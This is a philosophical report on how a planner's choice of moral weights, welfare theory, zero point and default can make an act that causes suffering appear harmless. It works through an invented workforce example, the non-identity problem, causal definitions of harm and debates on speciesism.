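# Harm that does not count by the planner's own standards: moral accounts, offsetting, and who decides what counts

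## How a harmful act can come out harmless in a moral account

A moral account is a weighted sum of the gains and losses that follow from an act. Whoever draws it up has to decide what a loss is and whose losses count, so an act that causes a great deal of suffering can come out as harmless. Take an invented example, the workforce case. A planner creates 100 workers whose lives go badly, at a welfare of -3 each, and their work gives 10 people who already exist +5 each. The account of this act is the sum, over all beings, of moral weight times change in welfare:

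A = Σ wᵢ × Δᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the change the act makes to the welfare of being i, and wᵢ is that being's moral weight, the number by which the planner multiplies its gains and losses. A being with a weight of 1 counts fully, and one with a weight of 0 does not count. The workers did not exist before the act, and not existing counts as zero welfare in the formula, so Δᵢ is -3 for each worker. The planner can do the sum in two ways.

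- Counting only the 10 existing people: (10 × 1 × 5) + (100 × 0 × -3) = +50
- Counting everyone: (10 × 1 × 5) + (100 × 1 × -3) = 50 - 300 = -250

The workers' lives are equally bad on both lines. Only the weight on them differs.

The planner may be a person, an institution or any other agent that chooses a course of action and judges it by its own values. Those values make up the planner's standard, which sets out what is good or bad for a being, which beings count, and how much. The workforce is an example of what this report calls a harm generator, meaning anything a planner sets up that regularly produces suffering, whether or not the planner's standard counts that suffering. The term is not established, and the relevant philosophical arguments are scattered across work on the nature of harm, moral offsetting (making up for a harm by doing a separate good), population ethics (which deals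 with acts that change who will exist), and moral relativism.

Adding up outcomes like this is typical of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. The best-known version, classic utilitarianism, holds that an act is right if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than it would be for any other act open to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. One claim is that the consequences for all people or sentient beings matter, not only those for the agent, the agent's society, present people or some other limited group. A planner can drop that claim and keep the rest, at least for the beings still counted. Such a planner still adds up totals, values only pleasure and the absence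 of pain, looks for the best available outcome, and counts the workforce as +50. Restricting the count to present people is enough to produce this result, because no worker exists when the planner decides.

### What a standard settles before any adding

The figure of -3 assumes a theory of welfare. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it, and it can be negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry gives the example of someone in terrible and permanent agony, whose life is worse for them than no life at all. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in. Hedonists hold that it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists that it is getting what one wants, and objective-list theorists that it is having certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge. If the workers hurt all day but want above all to do the work, a hedonist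 would score their lives by the pain, while a desire theorist might score them above zero. The planner's account would then improve although no worker felt any better. Some desire theorists would resist this result because they count only desires that would survive full information or therapy, but the planner would then have to decide which of the workers' desires meet that condition.

The result also depends on where the zero point is set. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* illustrates this with a simple program that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is the neutral point, a pleasure 0.2 above it can offset a pain 0.2 below it. If the neutral point is 1, most of the program's experience is suffering, and the rewards themselves don't determine which point is correct. In the workforce case, moving the zero point doesn't change the scores of the 10 existing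 people, because their +5 is a difference between two levels that move together. The workers have no earlier level, so their scores do change. Lowering the zero point by four gives each worker's life a score of +1, and the account becomes 50 + 100 = +150 with everyone counted. A planner could push this only so far, because a life of unbroken agony is below any zero point that a sensible theory of welfare would allow. The manoeuvre therefore works best on lives that are only moderately bad.

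A planner must also decide what counts as harming someone. On a comparative definition, to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Gardner (2014) shows the difficulty with two cases. Alice induces poor health in someone who would otherwise have been healthier, so she harms him by this test. Barbara selects for poor health, and the result is Billy, who has a life worth living and would not have existed had she chosen differently. Billy is no worse off than he would have been, so by the same test Barbara has not harmed him, although what she did seems objectionable in much the same way. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, holds that such cases do involve harm. The planner of the workforce might use the comparative test to argue that the workers, who would otherwise not have existed, have no alternative level of welfare to compare with.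 Their entries would then be left out, and the account would again total +50, even with every worker at full moral weight. This is a bolder claim than the one about Billy, because his life is worth living and the workers' lives are not.

A moral account also depends on who counts. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that utilitarians understand this as a requirement to include the being's interests in the calculation. Giving those interests a weight of zero therefore amounts to denying the being moral status. The entry also notes that people have routinely denied full status, or any status, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the physically disabled.

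A being without status can still affect the total through others. If each of the 10 beneficiaries lost one point of welfare from distress at the workers' condition, the planner would record +40 instead of +50. But the 10-point loss would count only the beneficiaries' distress, and the planner could avoid it by keeping the workers out of sight.

If each worker is given weight w, the account is 50 - 300w, which is positive for any w below one sixth, not only zero. A planner could sincerely say that the workers matter, give them a tenth of the weight of an existing person, and record the workforce at +20. *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter in an online introduction to utilitarianism, says that other consequentialist views may weigh people's interests differently, and describes these views as closely related to utilitarianism, with broadly similar practical implications. That may be right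 where the weights differ a little or few beings are affected, but it is wrong here, because the workers are so numerous and their losses so large that the weight on them decides whether the account is positive or negative.

Economists have built the same weight into formal models. Espinosa and Treich (2021), in *Animal welfare*, model a world of two species, in which humans consume animals, and define the level of antispeciesism as the weight on animals' welfare in the sum that represents the good of society. In their model, a higher weight on the animals increases meat consumption if and only if the animals' utility is positive. The workforce formula shows why we should expect such a result. When each worker's welfare is -3, the account comes to 50 - 300w, which falls as the weight w rises. If each worker's welfare were +3, the account would come to 50 + 300w, and a planner who gave the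 workers more weight would have more reason to create them. Giving beings more weight therefore counts against creating them only if their lives are bad.

Some fields also routinely leave beings out of the count. Espinosa and Treich (2025), in *Fairness judgments about animals*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,526 people in France and found strong support for valuing animal welfare directly in public decisions, and significant support for giving it at least equal consideration with human welfare. They note that this conflicts with the human-centred frameworks that dominate policy evaluation. The survey shows that an official account can give animal welfare a different weight from the one many of the people it is meant to serve would choose, though a survey of opinion cannot show which weight is right.

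Even a planner who counts everyone has to decide whether benefits may offset harms. Suppose the workforce served 70 people instead of 10. With everyone at full weight, the account is 350 - 300 = +50. The total is the same as when the planner served 10 people and ignored the workers, but here the planner has recorded the loss of 300 and judged that the benefits justified it, while the original account left the loss out.

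Some theorists deny that the 350 can offset the workers' -300. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) defends a family of theories of value that reject any intrinsic positive value whose creation could by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere. On such a view, the -300 is not offset however many people enjoy the product. The beneficiaries' gains could still matter if they were relief from the beneficiaries' own suffering, so a minimalist would ask whether the +5 represents relief of that kind. A medicine and a luxury might have the same score on the planner's scale but quite different scores on the minimalist's.

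A theorist can also refuse the cancellation by adding up goods and bads within each life but not across lives. There is then no single total, only the facts that 70 people gain and 100 live badly. Many non-utilitarians hold instead that a being with full moral status has a strong claim against interference, including against someone directly causing its suffering, and that this claim comes before any calculation of the best overall result. The claim can give way in extreme cases, such as when a very large number of lives are at stake, but even then there remains reason for strong regret, which a total like +50 cannot show.

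### What "harmless by the planner's standards" can mean

When a planner reports that the workforce is harmless by its own standards, it could mean one of three things. It may believe that the workers do not suffer. It may know that they suffer and give this no weight. Or it may hold that there is no fact about harm apart from some standard. These claims call for different replies, but someone who sees only the final +50 cannot tell which one the planner means.

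A planner who believes that the workers do not suffer has made a factual error. It may give each worker a full weight of 1 but enter a welfare change of 0 when the true figure is -3. Evidence about the workers' condition should then change the account's total from +50 to -250 without any change in the planner's values. Many moral disputes are partly factual in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) entry gives the example of people who disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects, and adds that self-interest can lead people to resist moral views that would make their own conduct look bad.

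Factual beliefs may be distorted in the same way. In the survey that accompanies their two-species model, Espinosa and Treich found that frequent meat eaters are more likely to think that farm animals have lives worth living. Experts on farm animals are also more likely to think this, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether people hold the belief because of what they know or because it suits them.

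A planner may know that the workers suffer but give their suffering no weight. It records the harm as -3 and multiplies it by 0, so more evidence of their pain will not change the total. The disagreement with such a planner is about values. The best-known attempt to find a disagreement of this kind through fieldwork is by the philosopher Richard Brandt, and is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry. In a study published in 1954, Brandt interviewed Hopi people in the American Southwest. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. One informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, but his informants did not think that animals are unable to feel pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He concluded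 that the disagreement over how to treat animals reflected a "basic difference of attitude".

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that practices and statements take their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider cannot be sure that the two groups are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too pessimistic about careful interviewing, and adds that the objection, if it succeeded, would leave both sides of the wider debate without empirical support. A narrower doubt seems harder to answer, which is that people might not object because they give the birds' pain no weight, or because they give it a small weight that the children's enjoyment outweighs. Brandt's evidence supports the claim that people can agree about suffering and still differ over how much it matters, but it does not establish that anyone gave the suffering no weight.

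Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in the best conditions for inquiry, with both sides well informed and reasoning well. How much actual disagreement is radical remains unsettled, partly because philosophers don't agree on what counts as a failure of reasoning. So it can be hard to tell whether a planner who gives the workers no weight would still do so after thinking it through, or has not thought about them for long enough.

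The remaining claim is relativism, which holds that an act is harmful or harmless only relative to some standard. Relativism doesn't change any entry in the account. A relativist can agree that each worker lives at -3, and can personally give the workers full weight, but denies that any set of weights is correct independently of anyone's standard. On one version, calling an act right means roughly that the speaker's own moral standards permit it, so the planner who calls the workforce permissible and the critic who condemns it may both be saying something true.

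This claim belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any facts make them true, and how anyone could know them. Whether to give the workers a weight of 0 or 1 is a question in normative ethics, which asks what is good or bad and what one ought to do. *Normative Ethics and Metaethics* (2015) compares the difference to that between science and the philosophy of science. A planner can therefore give the workers no weight without being a relativist. It may think zero is the objectively correct weight, in which case it has to allow that it could be wrong.

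In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) relies heavily on that possibility of error. Williams argues that most other societies, past and present, have been guilty of serious wrongdoing without knowing it, so ours probably is too. Williams also argues that present practices could be horribly wrong in many separate ways, and that even if each is unlikely, the chance that at least one is real deserves to be taken seriously. Both arguments allow for errors of fact and errors of value. A relativist who judges each society by its own standard could accept only part of the historical evidence. The relativist could include a society that misjudged whether its victims suffered, but not one that knew they suffered and whose standard gave them no weight.

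## How harm is measured, and what happens when the victim was created by the act

The moral account of the workforce has an entry of -3 for each worker only because the formula treats not existing as zero welfare. Many philosophers of harm would not choose to measure harm that way. On the comparative test, known in full as the counterfactual comparative account, harm means being worse off on balance than one would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition. Surgery shows why it appeals to people. A surgeon who removes a swollen appendix cuts the patient open and leaves her in pain, but without the operation she would have suffered more and soon died, so it seems natural to deny that the surgeon harmed her.

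But if a being who never exists has no level of welfare, a worker with a welfare of -3 is not worse off than if the planner had never created them. A strict comparative account would then imply that the planner has harmed nobody.

On a non-comparative account, someone suffers harm if she is in a state that is bad in itself, whatever would have happened otherwise. A life at -3 is bad in itself, so 100 beings suffer harm.

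### The non-identity problem

The gap in the comparative account extends beyond planners who manufacture workers, because ordinary policies also affect who will exist. Harman describes a lax policy on radioactive waste that would save the present generation some inconvenience. It would also change household routines, the location of plants and the jobs on offer, and so, after a while, who meets whom and when they conceive. Some of the people born under the policy will be deformed, suffer burns from acid rain or die young of cancer. Their lives are still worth living, and under a stricter policy they would never have existed. The policy therefore makes none of them worse off, yet it seems wrong because of what happens to them.

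This is the non-identity problem, which the philosophers Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka brought into the literature in the early 1980s. It is so named because the people who exist under one choice are not identical to those who exist under the other. The standard form concerns lives that Roberts (2019) describes as worth having but unavoidably flawed, which excludes the workers at -3. For a standard case, suppose the planner creates 100 workers who are in pain every day but whose lives come out at +1 overall, when it could have created 100 different workers, free of pain, at +4. The ten beneficiaries gain the same either way. The planner has chosen a total of +150 over one of +450, but no worker can complain that she would have been better off under the other plan.

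Parfit concluded that the correct theory of such cases, which he called Theory X, would not explain the wrong by its effects on particular people. An impersonal theory can condemn the planner simply because the world with the +4 workers is better. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that at least some impersonal theories imply the repugnant conclusion, on which a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose members live very well. The impersonal explanation is also a problem for anyone who wants to hold the planner to account, because it gives the workers in daily pain no special grievance. It treats their pain as part of the evidence that the planner brought about less good than it could have.

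### Comparing existence with non-existence

One reply is that we can compare existing with never existing. We can sensibly say that a life of unbroken agony is worse than no life, which seems to be such a comparison. If non-existence contains nothing good or bad for the worker, its value for her is arguably zero, so a life at -3 leaves her three points worse off.

The usual objection is that zero is a level of welfare. Someone in a dreamless coma might be at zero, but a being who never exists isn't at any level, just as a stone that never existed had no temperature. A defender can fall back on the claim that a life at -3 is bad for the person who lives it, and that this is a reason not to create her. That seems true, but it no longer compares her life with never existing, and it comes close to the non-comparative account.

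Even if it is legitimate to compare a life with never having existed, the comparison only shows harm in lives below zero. A worker at +1 is better off than if she had never existed, so by this measure the planner has benefited her, even though she is in pain every day. The philosopher Bennett Foddy goes further and treats a person's existence as an overall benefit to them. *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020), a doctoral thesis that compares the main accounts of harm, objects that on Foddy's view someone who is badly off from birth to death suffers no harm and only lacks benefits.

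Gardner, who raised this difficulty earlier with the cases of Alice and Barbara, compares the worker with a version of herself who exists without the pain. She would be better off without the pain, so it is a harm, even if no plan could have produced her without it. Unruh objects that far too many things are harms on this test. Most people would be better off with wings or a lifespan of 200 years, and Gardner is willing to accept that lacking these may be a harm. The test also has trouble with severity. Suppose one operation fails to raise a man's average intelligence, and another reduces a different man's high intelligence to average. Each man would be better off by the same amount if he were more intelligent, so the harms are equal on this test, although only the second man has lost anything.

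### Harman's case for harm in creation

Harman rejects the comparative principle that an action harms someone only if it makes her worse off. She proposes that causing a person pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity is enough to harm her, even if she would not otherwise have existed. On this view the surgeon does harm the patient, but the operation is permissible because the reason against cutting her is weaker than the reason against letting her die. Because Harman can explain why the surgery is permissible without denying the harm, the comparative principle loses much of its support.

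She also answers a critic who insists that "bad for someone" must mean "worse than something". The comparison can be with life in a healthy bodily and mental state, rather than with what would otherwise have happened. Pain and deformity are worse than that healthy state for anyone, including people whom the same act brought into existence.

Harman decides whether a harmful act is wrong by comparing the reasons for and against it. Under either waste policy, the people who come to exist will enjoy many good things, so the benefits are roughly parallel. Only the lax policy causes the cancers and burns, and its only advantage is convenience. The choice between creating workers at +1 and workers at +4 has the same structure. Either group would have lives worth living and would serve the ten beneficiaries equally well, but only the workers at +1 would live in pain, so creating them is wrong.

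The original workforce is harder to fit into this pattern, because the planner's alternative is to create nobody and leave ten people without their +5. Harman argues that reasons against harming are much stronger than reasons to benefit. She imagines a man whose years in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall than it would have otherwise, and who doesn't wish he had avoided them. His captors still harmed him and acted wrongly. If a victim's own larger gains cannot justify a harm like that, gains to ten other people look like a poor justification for harming the workforce. Harman allows creation that causes harm when the alternative would be tragic, or when the harms are modest and nobody could be created without similar ones, as in ordinary parenthood. The planner could use the first exception only if the +5 rescued the ten people from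 something dreadful.

Parfit had argued that harm cannot be what makes such acts wrong. In one example, Tammy and Patty each have a child who is born deaf. Tammy could have waited two months and conceived a hearing child, while Patty could only have a deaf one. They cause the same harm, but Tammy seems to act worse, so Parfit attributes the wrong to the alternative she passed up. Harman replies that few harms make an act wrong by themselves. Harm is a reason against acting, and whether the act is wrong depends on the reasons for it, which are much weaker in Tammy's case. This seems right, and it means that a planner can admit to harming the workers and still try to justify what it did. If it never records a harm, it avoids having to give a justification.

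Harman also asks whom the act would harm if the planner went ahead, and whether they would then have moral status. The answer is the same whatever the planner decides. She warns against first listing the beings that have moral status, including those who will exist in future, and then asking whether the act would harm any of them. If the planner decides against creating the workforce, the workers never exist and are not on the list, so this method implies there was no reason against creating them.

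A purely non-comparative account has a different weakness. If a thief takes £900 million from a billionaire who remains comfortably rich, the billionaire isn't in a bad state, but it would be odd to deny that she has suffered harm. Unruh therefore holds that someone suffers harm if she is either in a state of ill-being or has lower well-being than before. Harman offers only a sufficient condition for harm, which leaves the billionaire's case open. The table compares the accounts' verdicts.

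| Way of measuring harm | Workers at -3 | Workers at +1, in daily pain | Billionaire who loses £900m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative, non-existence has no value | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Comparative, non-existence counts as zero | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Harman's sufficient condition | Harm | Harm | Left open |
| Non-comparative only | Harm | Harm, in respect of the pain | No harm |
| Unruh's hybrid | Harm | Harm, in respect of the pain | Harm |

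Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg argue that the hybrid account wrongly implies harm when a temporary benefit ends, and that it misses the harm of death. Unruh contests both points in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (2024). Neither objection helps the planner, because the workers are alive and in a bad state throughout.

### Harm as a difference in utility

In 2022 two groups of researchers expressed the comparative idea mathematically, partly because automated systems in medicine and transport were starting to make decisions that could hurt people. Both groups used causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how each variable depends on others. Such models can be used to work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

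Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which need not be doing nothing. In simplified form, the harm of an action is

h = Σ P(y*) × max{0, U(default, y*) - U(actual, y)}

Here y is the actual outcome, and y* is a possible outcome under the default. P(y*) is the probability of y*, given everything that did happen, and U is the utility of the person affected. The formula averages how much better each possible default outcome would have been for that person, counting it as zero if it would have been no better. Benefit is the same sum with the subtraction reversed.

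Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the default is no treatment. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. The expected benefits are 0.3 for Treatment 1 and 0.4 for Treatment 2, so both have a net gain of 0.3.

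A planner who looks only at the net gain has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a further penalty equal to the expected harm multiplied by λ, a number that expresses aversion to harm. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The penalty can matter a good deal in practice. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

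Changing the default can change the verdict even if nothing else changes. Suppose a patient with the disease goes untreated and dies. If a passing stranger with no duty of care decided not to treat him, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero because the action and the default are the same. If a doctor ignored guidelines that called for treatment 1, the natural default is treatment 1. That treatment had a 60% chance of saving him, assuming it works as often on patients who would otherwise die as it does on patients in general, so the harm is 0.6.

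If the default for the workforce is "create nobody" and non-existence has a utility of zero, each worker suffers a harm of max{0, 0 - (-3)} = 3. That makes 300 in all, against a benefit of 50 to the ten beneficiaries. If non-existence has no defined utility, the formula lacks a term and gives no answer. A planner who has run such workforces for decades might instead take "run the workforce as usual" as the default. The harm to each worker is then max{0, -3 - (-3)} = 0, and closing the workforce would harm the ten beneficiaries by 50. Richens and colleagues stress that a default is only a point of comparison and carries no moral approval. The harm is zero here because the calculation compares the usual workforce with itself.

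### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility d, a level below which an outcome can count as harm. Utilities in their model run from 0 to 1. To fit the workforce to this scale, let welfare of -10 be 0, zero welfare be 0.5 and +10 be 1. A worker at -3 then has a utility of 0.35. An action harms someone if it meets the conditions H1 and H2, and strictly harms her if it also meets H3:

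- H1: the outcome has a utility below d.
- H2: there is an alternative action such that doing the actual one instead causes this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

Suppose the default d and the utility of non-existence are both 0.5. The worker's utility is 0.35, which is below d, so H1 holds. H2 holds because creating her rather than nobody caused an outcome of 0.35 rather than 0.5, and H3 holds because 0.5 is not worse than 0.35. The planner has therefore strictly harmed her. If we lower d to 0.35, on the grounds that workers of this kind never have more, H1 fails because her utility is no longer below d. There is then no harm, although nothing about the worker's life or the planner's options has changed.

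Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, but arguably not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure and the utilities can be the same in both cases, with only the default differing. Basing the default on custom is plausible for tips but would be alarming as a general rule, because the people who have always fared worst would get the lowest default.

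H2 blocks the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing. If a rival would have created the same workers in the same conditions had the planner not done so, the workers would have been no better off without the planner's act, so on the simple comparative account it did them no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets us keep some facts as they actually were while we change the act. In their example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, if we hold fixed that the rival created nobody, the planner's act caused the workers' condition.

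On the simplest model, which has one variable for the planner's choice and one for the outcome, the definition does not count the workers at +1 as harmed. Their utility is 0.55, so H1 holds if the default d is set at 0.75 to represent a decent life. But every alternative leaves a given worker uncreated, at 0.5. None is better for her, so H2 fails however high the default is. Requiring an attainable improvement therefore brings back the non-identity problem, but Beckers and colleagues have a good reason for the requirement. Without it, a surgeon who gives an incurable patient the best available relief would harm him simply because the patient falls short of full health.

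The verdict therefore also depends on which options the model contains. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If the manufacturer's model has only those two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob proposes a third option, in which the car alerts him and he steers clear. If he is right that this was possible, the harm was strict. Similarly, if the planner could have created the same workers and treated them better, adding that option would satisfy H2 for the workers at +1, but a planner who alone draws up the list of options can leave it out.

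The two groups disagree about whether to measure harm against a default action or a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the standard treatment is the obvious default action, so the formula gives no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the question calls for a comparison with no treatment, which does give harm. In their own counterexample, Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if Alice had given him her golf clubs. For the robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be above Bob's utility after it, but then Alice also harmed Bob by keeping her clubs. Choosing a separate default action for each agent avoids this result and helps sort out who did what, but it also gives a planner more room to pick a convenient comparison.

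### Whose values set the parameters

Both definitions make harm relative to a utility function and a default. That doesn't make harm relative to the planner's values, even though somebody has to choose these inputs and the planner draws up the account. A drug's effectiveness is also relative, because a trial may compare the drug with a placebo or with the best existing treatment, and the results can differ. But once we have settled on a comparison, the manufacturer's hopes don't affect the result.

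Neither definition gives the planner's values special status. In Richens and colleagues' definition, U describes the preferences of the person affected, and the agent may have a different goal and know nothing of those preferences. Beckers and colleagues also typically use the victim's utility, but they allow exceptions, such as using a parent's utility to judge whether refusing a child ice cream is harmful. That exception is reasonable because parents usually know more than a small child about what is good for the child, and care about it. The same reasoning doesn't justify using a planner's utility in place of the workers' when the planner creates them for the sake of ten other people.

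Measuring harm by the victim's utility doesn't settle everything, because a planner who designs its workers may also design their preferences. If it makes them want the work above all else, a utility function based on their desires is partly the planner's own product. One based on their feelings would be harder to manipulate in this way, but choosing it means taking a side between theories of welfare. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that the comparative account only seems neutral between such theories, because our judgements about harm already rely on implicit views about well-being.

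Choosing the default also involves moral judgement. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, but she does if she is a shop clerk keeping a set he has already paid for, because he is entitled to them. Beckers and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about the right default, for instance over whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed him. They also say that anyone who makes a claim about harm has to justify both the utility function and the default, which applies equally to a claim that there was no harm. A planner who reports no harm to the workers at -3 might have denied that non-existence can be compared with existence, set the default at or below -3, or used a utility function other than the workers' own. The low default is especially hard to defend, because -3 is just the level at which the planner chose to create them.

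## How leaving beings out of the count removes their suffering from the account

A planner can agree that each worker at -3 suffers a harm of 3 and still report no harm if it multiplies that 3 by a moral weight of zero. Under the account's formula, anyone can have a weight of zero. The two derivations below are this report's own and show how far a planner could go if it were free to choose the weights.

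### What a free choice of weights allows

Let the harm that a planner records for an act be the weighted sum of the losses:

H = Σ wᵢ × max{0, -Δᵢ}

Suppose the planner gives a weight of 1 to every being the act does not make worse off, and a weight of 0 to every being it does. Only beings with no loss are then counted, so H = 0. This works for any act. In the workforce case, it keeps the 10 beneficiaries, drops the 100 workers and gives the same +50 as before. If an act makes everyone worse off, the planner counts nobody. Changing the definition of harm doesn't prevent this, because the planner can leave out whichever beings the new definition picks out as harmed.

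A planner may also want to claim that its act was the best one available. Suppose it chose act a from a finite list of options, and the alternatives were b₁, b₂ and so on. Write uᵢ(x) for the welfare of being i under option x, with non-existence counting as zero, and let each option's score be the weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Now suppose that one being, k, fares better under a than under every alternative. Fix everyone else's weight at any value. Act a then scores higher than an alternative bⱼ whenever

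wₖ × [uₖ(a) - uₖ(bⱼ)] > Σ wᵢ × [uᵢ(bⱼ) - uᵢ(a)]

where the sum on the right runs over everyone except k. The bracket on the left is positive, so the left side grows without limit as wₖ rises, while the right side stays where it is. Each alternative therefore has a threshold that wₖ must pass, and a weight above the highest threshold makes a come out best. The list has to be finite because an infinite list might have thresholds that rise for ever, with no highest one.

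For example, suppose the planner gives everyone a weight of 1 except one favoured beneficiary. Compared with creating nobody, the workforce gives the other nine beneficiaries a total of 45 points while the workers lose 300, a net loss of 255. The favoured man gains 5, so the workforce comes out ahead if his weight is above 51. Now add the option of a machine that does the work slightly less well, with nobody suffering and each of the ten beneficiaries gaining 4. The favoured man is 1 point better off with the workforce than with the machine, but everyone else combined is 291 points worse off. To favour the workforce, the planner must now give him a weight above 291, which is absurd for one person but still possible to assign.

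Unless the planner gives some beings negative weights, some options can't come out best. If two people could get 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, or 4 each, no weights will make the equal split come out best, because its score is always below the average of the other two. Nor can an act that is worse for everyone than some alternative, though the planner could still record zero harm for both acts. These exceptions are narrow, so a free choice of who counts rules out almost nothing.

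It doesn't follow that every choice of weights is equally good. A researcher who may discard any observations she likes can make her data fit almost any line, but some ways of discarding data are still sounder than others, so she should have to justify what she discards.

One modest requirement is that the planner keep the same weights from one decision to the next. A planner that gives one man a weight of 52 would then have to approve of taking a point of welfare from each of 51 other people to give him one point. Few planners would accept that, and a planner that resets its weights for every decision is not applying a standard. The requirement rules out weights tailored to a single act, but it doesn't protect the workers, because a planner can consistently give them a weight of zero.

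### Displacement

A planner can improve its account without changing its weights by moving suffering from beings it counts to beings it does not. Suppose 10 people it counts do a task that causes each of them 5 units of suffering. The planner moves the task to beings with a weight of zero. They are less suited to it, so 20 are needed, and each of them also suffers 5 units. The account improves from -50 to 0, while total suffering rises from 50 to 100.

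The planner could instead redesign the task so that it no longer hurts, but this would impose 1 unit of effort and discomfort on each of the ten.

| Option | Borne by the 10 counted | Borne by the 20 uncounted | Total suffering | Planner's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the task as it is | 50 | 0 | 50 | -50 |
| Move the task | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Redesign the task | 10 | 0 | 10 | -10 |

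The planner moves the task, which causes the most total suffering of the three options. It would do the same if the move needed 2,000 beings instead of 20, since it leaves their suffering out of the comparison. Checking the results would not reveal a problem if the planner surveyed only the ten it counts, because they are better off.

A small positive weight is not enough to prevent this. Sparing counted beings S units of suffering by causing T units to beings of weight w changes the account by S - wT, which is an improvement whenever w is below S/T, here one half. A planner who sincerely gave the twenty a weight of 0.4 would record an improvement of 10 and go ahead, although it would stop if the number of beings needed rose from 20 to 25.

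### Reasons for leaving a being out

Anyone who wants others to accept an account that leaves some beings out has to give a reason for the exclusion. Philosophers have debated such reasons longest in the case of animals. Peter Singer holds that we must give equal weight to like interests, whoever has them. *The Speciesism Debate* (Hopster, 2019) explains that this doesn't require equal treatment. Two starving animals of different species may need different food, but their interest in not starving counts equally. Singer calls the habit of favouring one's own species speciesism, and considers it a prejudice on a par with racism and sexism.

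Shelly Kagan has replied that it might matter morally whose pain it is. He takes seriously, without fully endorsing, the idea that human pain counts for more simply because it belongs to a human. Kagan admits that this idea rests on intuition, but he says the same of Singer's claim that the line between sentient and non-sentient beings matters. Hopster answers that Singer's intuition has more support. It fits with values of fairness and non-discrimination that most people already hold, and Kagan doesn't explain why a racist could not say that it matters whether the pain belongs to a white man. The planner could likewise say that it matters whether the pain belongs to one of the ten.

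Hopster also thinks Singer's principle may have limited reach, because species' interests often differ too much for "equal consideration" to have a clear meaning. It is hard to say, for example, what interest of a cow's would correspond to a person's interest in finishing a novel. But this difficulty does little to help the planner justify leaving out a workforce whose main complaint is pain.

#### Williams on the human prejudice

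Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" defends favouring human beings, and Julian Savulescu, one of its critics, calls it the most sophisticated defence of that view. (A different Williams wrote about unnoticed moral catastrophes.) Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out the argument and defends it. Williams begins by denying that anything has importance from the point of view of the universe. He argues that because our ethics comes from us, it is no surprise that human beings matter more to us than other creatures, and that we can say this without claiming that they matter more in some absolute sense.

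Critics usually want moral concern to depend on a property such as sentience, rationality or moral agency instead of membership of the human species. Williams asks why those properties should count. If critics answer that the properties matter to us, the same is true of being human. If they answer that the properties are simply better, they seem to imagine that our favourite properties are being "cheered on by the universe". Williams thinks the critics' position is no better founded than the one it was meant to replace.

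Savulescu answers that pain is bad, and that its badness gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care, without any need for a cosmic order. Grau objects that this assumes a view of reasons that Williams had argued against at length. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Grau adds that if there are reasons independent of our motives, some might be reasons to care about humanity in particular. This is a fair reply to Savulescu, but it doesn't settle whom the planner should care about, because such reasons might equally require it to care about the workers.

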